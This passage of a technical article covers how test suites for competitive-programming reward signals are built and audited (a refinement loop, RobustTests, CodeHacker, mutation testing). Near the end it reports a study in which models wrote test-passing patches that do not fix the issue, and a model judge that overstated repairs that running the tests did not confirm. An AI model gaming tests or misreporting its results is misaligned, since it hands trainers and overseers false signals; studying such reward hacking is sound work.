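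For the same reason, neither rate is guaranteed to improve in a given round. After the model edits the generator, even the commands it left unchanged can produce different tests, because the edited program may use the random numbers from the same seed differently. An edit could therefore accidentally remove a test that used to catch a bug.

The trade-off would be weaker if a program didn't need a perfect score. When Xu and colleagues use generated tests to choose among several candidate programs, they take the one that passes the most tests. Suppose a test is wrong about the reference solution with probability α, and exposes any given incorrect candidate with probability at least δ. If δ is larger than α and the tests are independent, the chance of choosing an incorrect candidate is at most

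```
(N - 1) × exp(-K(δ - α)² / 2)
```

for N candidates, at least one of them correct, and K tests. More tests help here even if some are wrong. With 16 candidates, α = 10%, δ = 30% and 400 tests, the limit is about 0.5%. By contrast, if each of just 40 tests had an independent 10% chance of rejecting a correct program, a suite that required a perfect score would accept that program only about 1.5% of the time. Counting passes only ranks the candidates, however. It doesn't establish that the best one is correct, which is what a pass-or-fail reward needs.

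### A worked example

In this made-up example of the loop, the problem is to find the largest sum of a non-empty run of neighbouring numbers in a list of *n* whole numbers. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, 1, the answer is 5, from 4 − 1 + 2. The list has between 1 and 200,000 numbers, each between −1,000,000,000 and 1,000,000,000, and the time limit is two seconds.

The reference solution goes through the list once and keeps the best sum so far, which starts at −10^18 so that any real sum will beat it. The pool has four correct and six incorrect programs:

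| Program | Method or bug |
|---|---|
| A (correct) | Same method as the reference solution |
| B (correct) | Compares running totals, with the best sum starting at −10^18 |
| C (correct) | Uses the first number as the starting value |
| D (correct) | Splits the list in half repeatedly until single numbers remain |
| E (incorrect) | Stores the running total in 32 bits, so it overflows above about 2.1 billion |
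| F (incorrect) | Starts the best sum at 0, so it prints 0 if every number is negative |
| G (incorrect) | Resets a negative running total to 0 before comparing it with the best sum, so it also prints 0 if every number is negative |
| H (incorrect) | Tries every run, which takes quadratic time; written in C++ |
| I (incorrect) | Same method as H, but written in Python, which is much slower |
| J (incorrect) | Skips the last number |

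Programs E, G, H, I and J also start the best sum at −10^18. The first draft of the tests has three commands:

```
./gen -n 0 -kind mixed -limit 10
./gen -n 7 -kind mixed -limit 10
./gen -n 3 -kind constant -limit 10
```

The first command produces an empty list, which is illegal. The second produces the list of seven numbers above, and the third produces 10, 10, 10.

On the empty list, the reference solution never updates its starting value, so it prints −10^18, which becomes the expected output. A and B print the same number and pass. C crashes because there is no first number to read, and D crashes after repeatedly splitting the empty list. Half of the correct programs fail, so TPR is 50%.

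Among the incorrect programs, J fails the third test because it adds up only two of the three tens. F fails on the empty list because it prints 0 instead of −10^18. The other four pass everything, so TNR is 2/6, or 33%. J's failure comes from its real bug, but F's does not. F's real bug is its answer to all-negative lists, and the suite has no such list.

The report lists C and D as correct programs that failed, and E, G, H and I as incorrect programs that passed. F isn't in the report because the suite rejected it. The model sees that both correct programs failed on a list with no numbers, which the constraints forbid, and removes that command. From the code of G, it works out that the suite needs an all-negative list. The generator can't make one, so the model edits the line that sets the range of the numbers. It also adds a longer list of large numbers to catch the overflow and the slow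 programs:

```
Edit the generator
  search:   int lo = -limit, hi = limit;
  replace:  int lo = -limit, hi = (kind == "negative") ? -1 : limit;

Remove      ./gen -n 0 -kind mixed -limit 10

Add         ./gen -n 3 -kind negative -limit 10
            ./gen -n 20000 -kind constant -limit 1000000000
```

All four correct programs now pass. The all-negative list catches both F and G. The long list adds up to 20 trillion, which is far too large for E, and has about 200 million possible runs, which is too many for program I to try in two seconds. H still passes because it is written in C++ and can try them all in a fraction of a second. TPR is 100% and TNR is 5/6, or 83%, which is below the 90% target.

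The second report contains only H. The model recognises that the long list wasn't long enough and adds one of the maximum length:

```
Add         ./gen -n 200000 -kind constant -limit 1000000000
```

This list has about 20 billion possible runs, and H exceeds the time limit. Both rates are now 100%, so the loop stops after two revisions.

| Stage | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected | TPR | TNR |
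|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | A, B | F, J | 50% | 33% |
| Empty list removed, nothing added | A, B, C, D | J | 100% | 17% |
| After revision 1 | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, I, J | 100% | 83% |
| After revision 2 | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H, I, J | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows what would have happened if the model had only removed the empty list. TNR would have fallen from 33% to 17%, because F would have passed. The suite would have been no worse at finding real bugs, since it had never tested for F's bug.

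Shi and colleagues saw this masking effect on the 1,000 problems with several right answers. When they used improved validators to remove illegal tests from CodeContests+, TPR rose from 95.34% to 95.50% and TNR fell from 82.18% to 82.08%. The small changes are unsurprising because the dataset had already passed through validators.

Masking can also waste a revision. In the example, the all-negative list that the model added because of G happened to catch F too. Without G in the pool, F would have appeared in a report only after the model removed the empty list, and the model would have needed the second revision to catch it.

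The example also depends on having C and D in the pool. If A and B had been the only correct programs, both would have matched the reference solution on the empty list, and TPR would have been 100% from the start. The report would have contained no evidence against the illegal test, so the test could have stayed in the finished suite and rejected any new program written like C.

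## How much the loop improves acceptance and rejection rates

In the made-up example, both rates reached 100% after two revisions. On real problems the gains are smaller. Cai and colleagues ran the loop on 11,682 problems and measured the results on the whole cleaned pool, about 11 million solutions. They also measured three earlier datasets:

| Tests | Average tests per problem | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
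| CodeContests | 96 | 85.18% | 81.52% |
| CodeContests+, one run per command | 25 | 85.68% | 86.03% |
| CodeContests+, three runs | 62 | 85.05% | 88.82% |
| CodeContests+, five runs | 97 | 83.84% | 89.35% |
| HardTests | not reported | 68.06% | 89.17% |
| CodeContests-O, first draft (iteration 0) | not reported | 86.04% | 89.42% |
| CodeContests-O, iteration 1 | not reported | 89.20% | 89.62% |
| CodeContests-O, iteration 2 | not reported | 89.35% | 90.30% |
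| CodeContests-O, iteration 3 | 40 | 89.37% | 90.89% |

The finished tests have the highest TPR and TNR in the table. The preprint's abstract reports leads of 4.32 points in TPR and 9.37 points in TNR, but the first is over CodeContests+ with three runs per command and the second is over the original CodeContests. The finished tests lead the original CodeContests by 4.19 points in TPR and 9.37 in TNR. They lead CodeContests+ with five runs per command by 5.53 points in TPR and 1.54 in TNR.

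### What the loop adds to the first draft

GPT-5 wrote the first draft before any solution had run on it, so the loop can take credit only for what came afterwards. The lead over CodeContests breaks down as follows:

| Step | Change in TPR | Change in TNR |
|---|---|---|
| From CodeContests to the first draft | +0.86 | +7.90 |
| Revision 1 | +3.16 | +0.20 |
| Revision 2 | +0.15 | +0.68 |
| Revision 3 | +0.02 | +0.59 |

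The three revisions together raise TPR by 3.33 points and TNR by 1.47 points. They account for most of the improvement in accepting correct solutions, but about five-sixths of the improvement in rejecting incorrect ones came before the loop began.

The average problem has a pool of 309 correct and 594 incorrect solutions. At the average rates, the CodeContests tests would wrongly reject 46 of the correct solutions and wrongly accept 110 of the incorrect ones. The first draft would wrongly reject 43 and accept 63, and after three revisions it would wrongly reject 33 and accept 54.

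Some of the first draft's quality comes from the CodeContests+ generators it started from. Its TNR is 3.4 points higher than that of CodeContests+ at one run per command, and its TPR is barely higher.

Nearly all of the TPR gain comes from the first revision, while most of the TNR gain comes from the second and third. This makes sense because removing a faulty test is easier than finding an input that exposes a bug. Masking may also have limited the TNR gain in the first revision.

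TPR barely rose in the third revision. Its gain of 0.02 points is equivalent to the tests for two or three of the 11,682 problems going from rejecting every correct solution to accepting all of them. TNR was still rising by more than half a point per round when the loop reached its limit, so a fourth revision might have raised it further. The averages also understate the later gains for problems still being revised, because they include problems that had already met both targets and received no more revisions.

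It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the feedback itself. Each revision gives GPT-5 a report on misjudged solutions, but also another chance to check its work. Comparing against three revisions made without the report would separate the two effects, but Cai and colleagues do not do this. The large jump in TPR after the first report suggests that the feedback matters, because a model has no obvious way to tell which of its tests reject correct programs without running any programs. The later TNR gains are harder to attribute, since they could come partly from adding more commands.

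### More tests or better tests

Rerunning the CodeContests+ commands raised TNR at the expense of TPR, whereas the loop raised both rates.

The number of tests does not explain the difference. CodeContests-O has a higher TNR with 40 tests than CodeContests+ has with 97, at five runs per command. We can roughly estimate how CodeContests+ would do with 40 tests by interpolating linearly between its one-run and three-run versions, which gives a TPR of about 85.4% and a TNR of about 87.2%. CodeContests-O is about four points higher on both.

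Extra tests look better in Wang and colleagues' results, where the number of problems that met their standard of 90% on both rates rose steadily as runs per command increased from one to five. The average TPR can fall at the same time. For example, extra tests might move a problem from a TPR of 97% and a TNR of 88% to 95% and 91%, which brings it up to the standard but lowers the average TPR. Whether the extra tests are useful depends on whether someone plans to use every problem or only those that meet a threshold.

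Cai and colleagues also ranked the tests in each dataset by individual performance, then plotted TPR against TNR as they added the tests in that order. The CodeContests-O curve lies outside the others, so at any given TPR its tests reject more incorrect solutions. The curve moves outwards with each revision. These curves are better evidence than a single pair of averages, because making the tests stricter isn't enough to improve a curve.

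### What the checker contributes

Cai and colleagues ran each dataset twice, once with a plain comparison of outputs and once with a checker. The checker raised TPR on every dataset and slightly lowered TNR.

A checker is meant to raise TPR, but TNR also fell when one was added. Suppose an incorrect program for topological sorting crashes on graphs with no edges but otherwise prints valid orders that differ from the reference solution's. A plain comparison rejects it on almost any test, while a checker accepts it unless a test contains a graph with no edges. The higher TNR without a checker therefore includes programs rejected for the wrong reason. A checker that is too lenient would also lower TNR, and the averages don't show how much each cause contributes.

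Shi and colleagues' improved checkers raised both rates, but they replaced existing checkers, some of which had been too lenient. Cai and colleagues' baseline had no checker, only a plain comparison of outputs, which is very rarely too lenient.

The loop revises the checker along with the generator, so some of the 3.16-point gain in TPR from the first revision may come from better checkers and the rest from better tests. Cai and colleagues do not report the two effects separately.

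### Other measurements of the same datasets

Shi and colleagues measured several of the same datasets on 2,000 problems chosen at random from CodeContests+, half with one right output per input and half with several. The results are very different. Each cell gives TPR, then TNR:

| Dataset | Cai and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, one right output | Shi and colleagues, several right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
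| CodeContests | 85%, 82% | 99%, 76% | 85%, 78% |
| TACO | not measured | 96%, 84% | 83%, 85% |
| HardTests | 68%, 89% | 98%, 79% | 87%, 75% |
| CodeContests+ | 84–86%, 86–89% | 96%, 86% | 97%, 84% |
| CodeContests+ with added attacks | not measured | 96%, 96% | 96%, 96% |

Before measuring anything, Shi and colleagues removed every input that their validators flagged as illegal. Only 71% of the CodeContests inputs passed, and removing the rest probably explains much of that dataset's high TPR on ordinary problems. They also used only C++ solutions, copied Codeforces' Windows compiler setup, and applied their improved checkers to the problems with more than one correct output.

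The two studies' results for HardTests are the hardest to reconcile. About 97% of its inputs were legal, so the filter removed few of them, yet its TPR is 98% on ordinary problems in one study and 68% overall in the other. The trials by Zhou and colleagues and by He and colleagues fall in between. A few illegal inputs can lower TPR a lot if they cause many correct solutions to be rejected, and large inputs might make programs in slower languages exceed the time limit in one setup but not in another. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

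When HardTests filters out valid solutions, the cause must be faulty inputs, outputs or checkers, the way the programs were run, or bugs in the solutions that the official judge missed. Cai and colleagues suggest that HardTests specialises too much in edge cases, but valid edge cases can't reject programs that are really correct and fast enough.

The two studies even rank the datasets differently. In the first, HardTests rejects about as many incorrect solutions as the largest version of CodeContests+, and in the second it rejects clearly fewer. CodeContests-O's lead over the other datasets is therefore more informative than its absolute rates, because Cai and colleagues measured all the datasets themselves. The 96% TNR that Shi and colleagues reached by adding attacks was measured separately, so it doesn't show that their tests are stricter than CodeContests-O. They also wrote those attacks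 against submissions that had been passing, so their result has the same problem as testing CodeContests-O on the pool that supplied its feedback.

The rates can also depend on how a study counts failures. Xie and colleagues reran AtCoder's official tests on 26,682 submissions that the site had rejected, and the tests caught only 93.6% of them. Most of the rest had originally failed by running out of time, which they chose not to count as a bug.

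### What the averages hide

The average TPR is 89.37%, so some problems must have missed the loop's target of 95%. If the average gives each problem equal weight, at least 5.9% of the problems, nearly 700, missed it. This minimum assumes that every problem that met the target has a TPR of exactly 95% and every other problem has a TPR of zero, so the real number is probably much higher. If the problems that met the target average 99% and the others average 50%, about 2,300 missed it. The average TNR of 90.89% is above its target of 90%, but many individual problems could still be below that target.

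Bugs in accepted solutions could explain part of the shortfall. If about 4.4% of accepted solutions have bugs, as in Xie and colleagues' AtCoder sample, and the finished tests catch all of them, bugs would still account for less than half of the accepted solutions that the tests reject.

The effect on training depends on how the errors are spread across problems. An average TPR of 89% could mean that every problem's tests reject about 11% of correct programs. It could also mean that the tests for 11% of problems reject every correct program and the rest reject none, in which case removing the bad problems would eliminate these errors. Cai and colleagues report only averages, so their results do not show which is closer to the truth.

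Wang and colleagues published the acceptance and rejection rates for each problem in CodeContests+. They put the problems with both rates at 90% or above in a separate high-quality subset, but anyone using the dataset can choose a different threshold.

Wang and colleagues' results for the original CodeContests are hard to reconcile with the average TPR of 85% that Cai and colleagues report. If 4,000 of its 13,610 problems have a TPR of at most 10%, as Wang and colleagues found, the average over problems can't exceed about 74%, even with perfect scores on all the others. Part of the difference may come from checkers, which CodeContests lacks and which Cai and colleagues tried adding. Their cleaning step also removed supposedly correct solutions that failed the sample tests. And if they averaged over solutions instead of problems, popular problems would count for more.

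Cai and colleagues name the extra computation as the method's main limitation, but they don't report how much time or money it takes. With up to four rounds of testing, the method could require up to about 1.7 billion program runs, and GPT-5 could write up to 47,000 replies for the generators alone. The second and third revisions could account for up to half of each total, and they add 0.17 points of TPR and 1.27 points of TNR.

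### The preprint and the published paper

The figures so far come from the January 2026 preprint. Cai and colleagues report different ones in the abstract of the version published that July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The TPR there is 89.35% and the TNR is 90.30%, which match the preprint's figures for iteration 2. The margins fall to 4.30 and 8.78 points, again measured against two different datasets. The abstract does not explain the change, and the first author's web page lists the published paper with the preprint's figures.

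The change hardly affects TPR. But if the published figures describe the final tests and the first draft is unchanged, the loop raises TNR, the share of incorrect solutions rejected, by 0.88 points instead of 1.47.

### Tests written with expert help

*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached 100% on both acceptance and rejection rates by relying on people. The benchmark collects 456 problems from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics and the ICPC, and more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least five correct and 20 incorrect solutions for each problem.

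They began with the generator and validator system from CodeContests+, and people checked each validator by hand. The automatic tests still missed some incorrect solutions. They then recruited 67 competitive programmers, most with a Codeforces rating above 2000, to write tests that would make those solutions fail. GPT-5 attempts the same repair in the refinement loop.

The finished tests accept every correct solution in the collection and reject every incorrect one. This result is much stronger than that of CodeContests-O, but CodeContests-O has about 26 times as many problems and, on average, about 14 times as many solutions per problem.

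A perfect score on a small pool also leaves room for error. Suppose a test suite rejects all 20 incorrect solutions in a random sample that its writers have never seen. The suite could still accept up to about 14% of incorrect solutions overall, because a suite with that error rate would reject all 20 about one time in twenty. With 50 solutions, the limit falls to about 6%. Even these limits are too optimistic for *AetherCode*, because the experts could see the incorrect solutions when they wrote the tests.

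Its creators recognised the problem and did not rely on the score alone, particularly for problems with fewer than 50 incorrect solutions. A second team reviewed the tests for every problem, looking for mistakes contestants might make but that no collected solution contained. Each reviewer had won at least three ICPC gold medals and spent at least two years setting contest problems.

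## Choosing the correct and incorrect solutions that supply the feedback

The experts who reviewed *AetherCode*'s tests looked for mistakes that no collected solution contained. The refinement loop has no such step, since it revises a test suite only when the suite misjudges a program in the solution pool. A bug that none of those programs has will never appear in a report. In the worked example, the model added a list of the maximum length only because the pool included H, a slow C++ program. Without H, both rates would have reached 100% after one revision, and the finished suite would have accepted similarly slow programs.

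### What a pool of contest submissions contains

When Cai and colleagues cleaned the pool with the public sample tests, the average number of correct solutions per problem fell about 17%, from 373 in CodeContests+ to 309, and the average number of incorrect solutions fell about 19%, from 734 to 594.

An incorrect solution that runs but fails a sample test stays in the pool. Most test suites would reject such a program, so it raises TNR without giving the model feedback it can use.

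Correct solutions had to run and also get the samples right, a stricter rule that may have removed good programs. The official judge had accepted all of them, so when one in six fails in a new environment, the cause is more likely to be the environment (an outdated language version, for example) than a bug. Some may also have failed because of how outputs were compared, since a plain comparison with the sample output would discard correct solutions on problems with several right answers if they print a different one. Cai and colleagues do not specify which comparison they used at this step. If it was a plain one, the remaining solutions would tend to agree with the reference solution, and the loop would have less evidence that a checker is too strict.

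Sample tests are also too easy to reveal subtle bugs, so some solutions with **wrong labels** pass the filter. In Xie and colleagues' AtCoder sample, about 4.4% of accepted submissions had bugs. At that rate, about 14 of the 309 solutions labeled correct in an average pool would be wrong. A suite that rejected only those 14 would have a TPR of 95.6%, just above the loop's target of 95%. But on a problem where 6% of the accepted solutions have bugs, the loop can reach its target only by losing some of the tests that expose them. The prompt tells the model to replace the commands that generate those tests.

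A solution can also be wrongly labeled incorrect. A program that ran out of time on the judge's old server may finish in time on a newer machine. The report would then list it as an incorrect solution that passed, and GPT-5 would look for a bug that might not exist.

**Near-duplicate solutions** distort TNR because it counts programs rather than bugs. Suppose 540 of the 594 incorrect solutions share three common bugs, and each of the other 54 has a bug of its own. A suite that catches only the three common bugs has a TNR of 91%, which meets the loop's target even though the suite misses 54 of the 57 bugs. Real pools probably contain many near-copies, since a contestant whose program fails will often change one line and resubmit.

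Human mistakes may also differ from those of the policy. For example, in He and colleagues' tests, slowness was a more common fault in model-written programs than in human ones. For *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, expert programmers examined 125 failed submissions by people and 125 by OpenAI's o3-mini-high. They recorded whether the idea or the implementation was wrong, and whether the program failed the problem's sample tests. Labelling a solution pool in a similar way would show which of the policy's typical mistakes are missing from the pool.

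The policy's mistakes also change as it learns. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that almost all published error rates came from a fixed set of outputs. In one exception, a verifier that used no reference answers had its TNR fall from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. Gupta and Joshi consider a similar decline in test suites plausible but unproven. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

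### Scoring the tests on the pool that shaped them

Cai and colleagues measured the finished tests on the entire pool of solutions, which also supplied the feedback. They do not mention holding any solutions out.

Cai and colleagues don't state how many misjudged solutions go into each prompt. The prompt template has one slot for correct solutions that failed and another for incorrect solutions that passed, and it sets no limit on either. At the first draft's average error rates, including every misjudged solution would put 43 correct and 63 incorrect programs in the prompt. A single bad test could add hundreds more, so Cai and colleagues may well have included only a selection. In that case, some of the programs were never shown to GPT-5, but the loop still used their results to decide when to stop.

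Tests that overfit to the pool can still be valid. If an input is legal and its expected output is right, a program that fails on it is wrong, even if the model wrote the test with that program in mind. But the score doesn't measure how well the tests catch bugs outside the pool. For example, suppose a problem allows 200,000 numbers and one program in the pool reserves space for only 100,000. A test with 120,000 numbers could break that program, but would miss the same bug in a program with space for 150,000.

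The TPR is more vulnerable. The loop can raise it by deleting a good test that fails an incorrect solution mislabelled as correct, or by adjusting the checker to accept the particular outputs that the pool's correct solutions print, even though another correct program might print something else.

However, overfitting could have inflated only the gains made after the first draft, 3.33 points in TPR and 1.47 in TNR, because GPT-5 wrote that draft before it had seen any reports. Those gains could disappear on new programs, and the finished tests could even do worse than the first draft if GPT-5 removed commands that were useful outside the pool.

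### A sound split

A fair measurement would set some programs aside before the loop starts. Choosing them at random is not enough, because copies of the same bug would end up on both sides. Three held-out sets would test for different problems:

| Held-out set | How to choose it | What a low score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| New solutions | A random fifth of the correct and incorrect solutions | The tests fit individual programs |
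| New bug types | Whole groups of incorrect solutions that fail the same tests | The tests miss bugs that no report described |
| Model-written solutions | Programs sampled from the policy early and late in training | Human submissions are a poor guide to the policy's mistakes |

A researcher could use tests from several earlier datasets to group programs by bug. The loop's own tests would be a poor choice because they are best at separating the bugs that the reports described. A held-out set should also include correct solutions that use different algorithms and languages, because in the worked example the empty list crashed C and D but not A and B.

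Model-written programs are the hardest to label as correct or incorrect, because nobody can submit thousands of them to a public judge. When a problem's official tests are published, as they are for the USA Computing Olympiad, researchers can run the programs on those tests instead.

The loop also uses the two rates to decide when to stop, so they should be measured on a separate set of programs that is not used for the final score. The most useful result would be the change from the first draft to the last revision on each held-out set. This would require little beyond running the programs, but it would leave the model fewer examples to learn from.

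### RobustTests: faulty programs written by a model

RobustTests, a method by Zhang and colleagues, gets its incorrect programs from the language model Kimi-K2 instead of relying on human submissions. The model receives a problem and a correct solution and writes faulty Python versions of the solution. One prompt asks for faults that appear on edge cases, another for faults in rarely used parts of the logic, and a third for faults on special inputs. They run each prompt three times.

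The method then runs every faulty program on the existing tests and keeps only those that pass some tests and fail others. A program that fails every test is too obviously broken to be useful, and one that passes them all might be correct. If several programs fail exactly the same tests, the method keeps only one.

The six incorrect programs from the worked example can illustrate this. They try to find the largest sum of a run of neighbouring numbers. A cross means that the program fails the test:

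| Test | E: overflows | F: starts at 0 | G: resets to 0 | H: slow, in C++ | I: slow, in Python | J: skips last number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing: 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, 1 | | | | | | |
| Existing: 10, 10, 10 | | | | | | ✗ |
| Existing: −2, −5, −3 | | ✗ | ✗ | | | |
| Existing: one billion, 20,000 times | ✗ | | | | ✗ | ✗ |
| New: 5, 5 | | | | | | ✗ |
| New: −7, −9 | | ✗ | ✗ | | | |
| New: −4 | | ✗ | ✗ | | | ✗ |
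| New: one billion, three times | ✗ | | | | | ✗ |

F and G have the same pattern on the existing tests, and keeping only one of them loses nothing because both go wrong whenever every number is negative. E and I also have the same pattern, but E overflows and I is too slow. The only existing test that catches either program is both long and full of large numbers, so it catches both bugs. If the method keeps E and drops I, it has no slow program left, because H, which is also slow, passes all the existing tests and was already removed. Yet H is a false positive of the existing suite, the type of error that new tests are meant to fix.

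Next, the model receives batches of the remaining faulty programs and writes tests that the correct solution should pass and at least one faulty program should fail. It writes these tests as text, without a generator, so they are short. In the table, the four new tests target E, F and J.

A validator then removes illegal inputs, and the reference solution's outputs replace those the model wrote. The method also drops any test that every faulty program passes, such as the list of seven numbers.

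Finally, it reduces the number of tests, to about 40 per problem in the experiments. It represents each test by which faulty programs fail it, and a standard clustering method, k-means, groups tests with similar patterns. The method takes tests from each group in turn, starting with those nearest the group's centre. If the pool contains E, F and J, the seven remaining tests fall into four groups:

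- 10, 10, 10 and 5, 5, which only J fails
- −2, −5, −3 and −7, −9, which only F fails
- the two lists of billions, which E and J fail
- −4, which F and J fail

If the suite has room for only four tests, the method keeps one from each group. The two lists of billions look interchangeable, so it could keep the shorter one. The finished suite would then accept program I, which the old suite rejected.

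### The RobustTests audit

Zhang and colleagues give the example of recovering a tree's edge lengths from its sums of distances. The problem started with 177 existing tests and 12 faulty programs, and the model wrote 75 more tests. The validator removed two of the 252 tests, and two others caught no faulty program, which left 248. The method then chose 40 of these.

The validator checks that the edges form a tree and that the sums are in range, but not that whole-number edge lengths could produce those sums, so it accepted the illegal eight-node chain described earlier. The test that the paper presents as representative of the new ones has the same fault. This six-node chain has the sums 15, 12, 9, 9, 12 and 15. By the same reasoning as before, its first edge would have to be three-quarters of a unit long.

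In the wider audit, the validators rejected around 30% of the tests, and about 10% of the tests they accepted were illegal. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tests they inspected by hand to get the 10% figure. If that rate holds for the finished suites, a suite of 40 tests contains about four illegal ones on average. In the tree example, the validator rejected less than 1% of the tests, so a low rejection rate can mean that the validator is too permissive.

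Illegal tests can also put correct programs in the pool of faulty ones, because the method treats a program as faulty if it fails an existing test. The model would then try to write tests that break a correct program, and any test that succeeded would probably be faulty too.

### Measuring the variety of tests

Zhang and colleagues measure the diversity of a suite with a score that they call Test case Space Polarization (TSP):

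```
TSP = (1/M) × Σ [ -(n_s / N) × log2(n_s / N) ]
```

M is the number of faulty programs and N is the number of tests. The sum runs over every *s* in S. The paper defines S as the set of tests and n_s as the frequency of test *s* in the suite.

Taken literally, this definition doesn't measure diversity. If no test is repeated, every n_s is 1 and the formula reduces to log2(N)/M. Any two suites of 40 different tests would get the same score for a given pool, so the formula could not rank the suites that Zhang and colleagues compare.

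The formula makes more sense if *s* is a pattern of failures and n_s is the number of tests with that pattern. The sum is then the entropy of the patterns, a standard measure of how evenly the tests are spread among them. In the example, three patterns occur twice each and a fourth occurs once among the seven tests. Their entropy is about 1.95 bits, and dividing by the three faulty programs gives a TSP of 0.65. The four selected tests all have different patterns, so their entropy is 2 bits and their TSP is 0.67.

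Zhang and colleagues report that RobustTests scores 7% higher than CodeContests+, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the tests catch more bugs. A set of three tests, one that only F fails, one that only J fails, and one that only F and J fail, would score 0.53 without ever catching E. A single test that E, F and J all fail would score zero. An illegal test can also raise the score if it produces an unusual pattern of failures.

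### CodeHacker: attacking accepted programs

Shi and colleagues start with the programs that RobustTests would discard. They found about 6,000 human submissions that the official judge rejected but the CodeContests+ tests accepted. The official verdict is evidence that each program has a bug, even though those tests missed it.

The CodeHacker system works on one program at a time. A language model reads the code, identifies possible bugs and tests for them with small inputs. If a possible bug is that the program fails on disconnected graphs, for example, the model can run the program on a graph of two unconnected points. It can also write Python code to calculate how many steps the program would take on the worst-case input, or whether a number would exceed 64 bits. It then writes a C++ generator to produce a full-size input meant to make the program fail.

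Other attacks come from stress tests, which use extreme sizes and shapes, and from a method for programs that compare strings by their hashes. These programs calculate a number from each string and assume that equal numbers mean equal strings. Ordinary random tests would almost never break this assumption, but with four billion possible hash values, about 75,000 random strings give an even chance that two have the same value. Only about 0.4% of the submissions used such hashes, and CodeHacker broke all of them.

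An attack counts as successful only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it, and the target program fails. Expert programmers inspected 600 successful attacks and confirmed that all were legal.

The extra tools made little difference to the success rate. With GPT-5-Mini, CodeHacker broke 51.4% of the programs, compared with 49.9% without the analysis step and 50.1% without the stress tests. Turning off the model's reasoning mode had a much larger effect, lowering DeepSeek V3.2's success rate from 65% to 24%.

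Adding the attacks to CodeContests+ lowered its TPR by about 0.2 points, both on ordinary problems and on those with several right answers. Good tests can cause such a drop when they reject incorrect solutions that were mislabeled as correct.

Suppose neither the official tests nor the local ones for the problem in the table included an all-negative list. Programs F and G would then be in the pool as correct solutions, alongside A, B, C and D, and all six would pass the local tests. If a new test written to catch J used the single number −4, F and G would fail it too. TPR would fall from 100% to 67%, even though the new test had improved the suite.

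A fall in TPR can also come from an illegal input, an error in the reference solution or a difference in running speed. Shi and colleagues have reason to suspect wrong labels because they had already refined the validators and checkers. To confirm a case, a researcher could check the input against the problem statement, then compare the outputs with a brute-force program's on a smaller input that shows the same bug. The refinement loop could use the share of solutions labelled correct that fail a test as a quicker warning sign. If 300 of 309 pass, the other nine may be mislabelled, but if half fail, the test is probably faulty.

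### Tasks without judged submissions

Most programming tasks come with at most a reference solution and no incorrect ones. Software engineers have long created incorrect programs by planting small bugs in a correct one, a technique called mutation testing. Each altered program is a mutant, and a mutant that passes all the tests suggests a gap in them.

However, some mutants behave exactly like the original. Estimates put these equivalent mutants at 5–20% of the total, and no program can identify all of them. In a refinement loop, an equivalent mutant would be a correct program labeled "incorrect", so no valid test could reject it.

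Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, had language models write mutants for short Python functions from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. One prompt included the existing tests and asked for a bug that would pass them all. A matching prompt left the tests out. Kiele and colleagues counted a mutant as a verified fault if it passed the existing tests but failed at least one test in a much larger suite:

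| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the existing tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Model doesn't see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based tool (mutmut) | 4.4% | 5.7% |

This suggests showing the current tests to the model when it writes incorrect programs for the pool. But the check needs the larger suite, which a new task lacks. Someone could instead run the mutant and the reference solution on many legal inputs and keep the mutant only if their outputs differ. Mutants are also a limited substitute for real submissions, because a small edit to a fast solution will rarely produce the naive method that a beginner might choose.

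The same idea works for larger projects. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real bug reports in software repositories. Each task has a description of the issue, the developers' fix (the reference patch) and tests from the project. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a method that makes small changes to the reference patch and keeps the versions that still pass every test. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests check a text-escaping function but never the code that turns web addresses into links. A patch that breaks the links therefore still passes, which shows that the project needs a test for that code.

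Asking a model for a wrong program is not enough to label the result as wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference patch on 11 of 49 SWE-bench tasks (22.4%). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. An earlier version of the paper reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but on three tasks the supposedly wrong patches were the reference fix. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched it.

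A patch can also behave differently from the reference patch without being wrong. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding model. Of these, 169 gave a different result from the reference on a case described in the issue. A model reviewer judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A new test that requires the reference patch's exact behaviour could reject the harmless ones.

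Rajan then had a model write tests to block the wrong patches on SWE-bench. Of the 105 tests that ran properly, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference patch, and any of these would have made its task impossible to pass. The faults included wrong import paths and checks for the opposite of the documented behaviour.

Asking another model to judge the tests was not a reliable substitute for running them. In a run without the reference-patch check, the judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

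Later repairs did much better when Rajan accepted a test only if the reference patch passed it and the wrong patch failed it. The method produced 290 such tests for 324 wrong patches in the training data. This result isn't directly comparable to the earlier one, because a repaired SWE-bench task had to reject every known wrong patch, while each later test had to reject only one.

These repairs have the same limitation as the refinement loop, since a test that blocks one wrong patch may miss others. Rajan has some evidence on this from DeepSWE, another repository benchmark. Rajan wrote tests for 12 wrong patches on eight tasks, then ran the tests on all 437 patches that had previously passed those tasks. The tests rejected the original 12 and 19 others. No one has reviewed those 19, so they may be wrong patches that the audit missed or valid ones that the new tests reject by mistake.

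## How test errors change the training signal

None of these methods removes every error from a test suite, so some rewards will be wrong. The effect on training depends on how much more often the suite rewards correct programs than incorrect ones, and on how often the policy solves the problem.

### From rewards to advantages

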